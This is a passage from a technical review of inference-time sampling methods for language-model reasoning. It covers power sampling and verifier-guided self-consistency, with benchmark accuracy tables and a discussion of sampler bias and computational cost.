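The gains were much less consistent in a test from October 2026. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the original chain with $\alpha = 4$, ten rewrites for each of 16 blocks, and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They ran ordinary and power sampling eight times each, and greedy decoding (which always takes the most likely token) once.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
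|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

The gains on MATH-500 were smaller partly because "ordinary sampling" already used a temperature of 0.6 and left out unlikely tokens. The gain for the 4-billion-parameter model also came from solving the same problems more reliably. Power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

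Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the one apparent gain amounts to about ten more correct answers among 240 responses. Under power sampling, the share of long responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The acceptance test may contribute to these failures, because a model in a loop often assigns the next token a probability near 1.

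A much simpler change did better in the same study. Forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with the word "Alright", as its RL-trained version does, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. Using the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues use this token replacement only for diagnosis, because it requires running both models at every step.

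### Verifier-guided self-consistency

Verifier-guided self-consistency (VGSC), from Fadeeva and colleagues, samples five solutions approximately from a tilted distribution and returns the most common answer. For each reasoning step, it draws proposals from the base model and accepts a proposal with probability $(V\hat Q)^\alpha$, where $V$ is the estimated probability that the step is correct and $\hat Q$ is the predicted probability that the solution will reach the right answer. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps with probability proportional to the odds of acceptance.

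If the acceptance probabilities are exact, an accepted step has the correct distribution, but the sampler used its fallback on 46% of steps at $\alpha = 1$ and on up to 71% at $\alpha = 20$. In the two-token example, if the acceptance probabilities are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, applying the rule to the first token gives A a probability of 52% instead of 44%. For $\alpha > 1$, the rule also takes the power of an average, as classifier-free guidance does. If half of a prefix's continuations certainly succeed and half certainly fail, the exact factor is 0.5 for any $\alpha$, but at $\alpha = 10$ the rule uses $\hat Q^{10}$, which is about 0.001.

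The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator and verifiers based on a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The table reports average accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The last column gives the estimated computation per MATH problem in trillions of operations. Beam search extends several partial solutions and keeps those with the highest scores.

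| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote over 25 responses | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Verifier-weighted vote over 25 responses | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Twisted SMC with 25 particles | 57.5% | 15,045 | 287.7 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211.4 |
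| Beam search on predicted success, with a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 216.5 |
| VGSC, $\alpha = 1$ | 59.5% | 10,138 | 194.5 |
| VGSC, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

At $\alpha = 1$, VGSC beat twisted SMC by 2 points with about a third less computation. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 added another 3.6 points, but because this strengthened the tilt, the extra gain is not evidence of more accurate sampling. The two beam searches without a vote differ only in what they score. Scoring step correctness gave lower accuracy than a single response, while scoring predicted success, an estimate of a prefix's value, added almost 11 points.

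The majority vote over 25 responses generated nearly as many tokens as VGSC at $\alpha = 10$ but used less than a sixth of the computation, because it never ran the 7-billion-parameter verifier. This was the largest majority vote in the table, so the table doesn't show how well voting would do with as much computation as VGSC.

Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. The noise reduced beam search's accuracy more than VGSC's, most clearly on the science questions. Even without added noise, widening the beam sometimes lowered accuracy. With a much smaller verifier of about 20 million parameters, guidance helped less on common-sense questions than on mathematics and logic.
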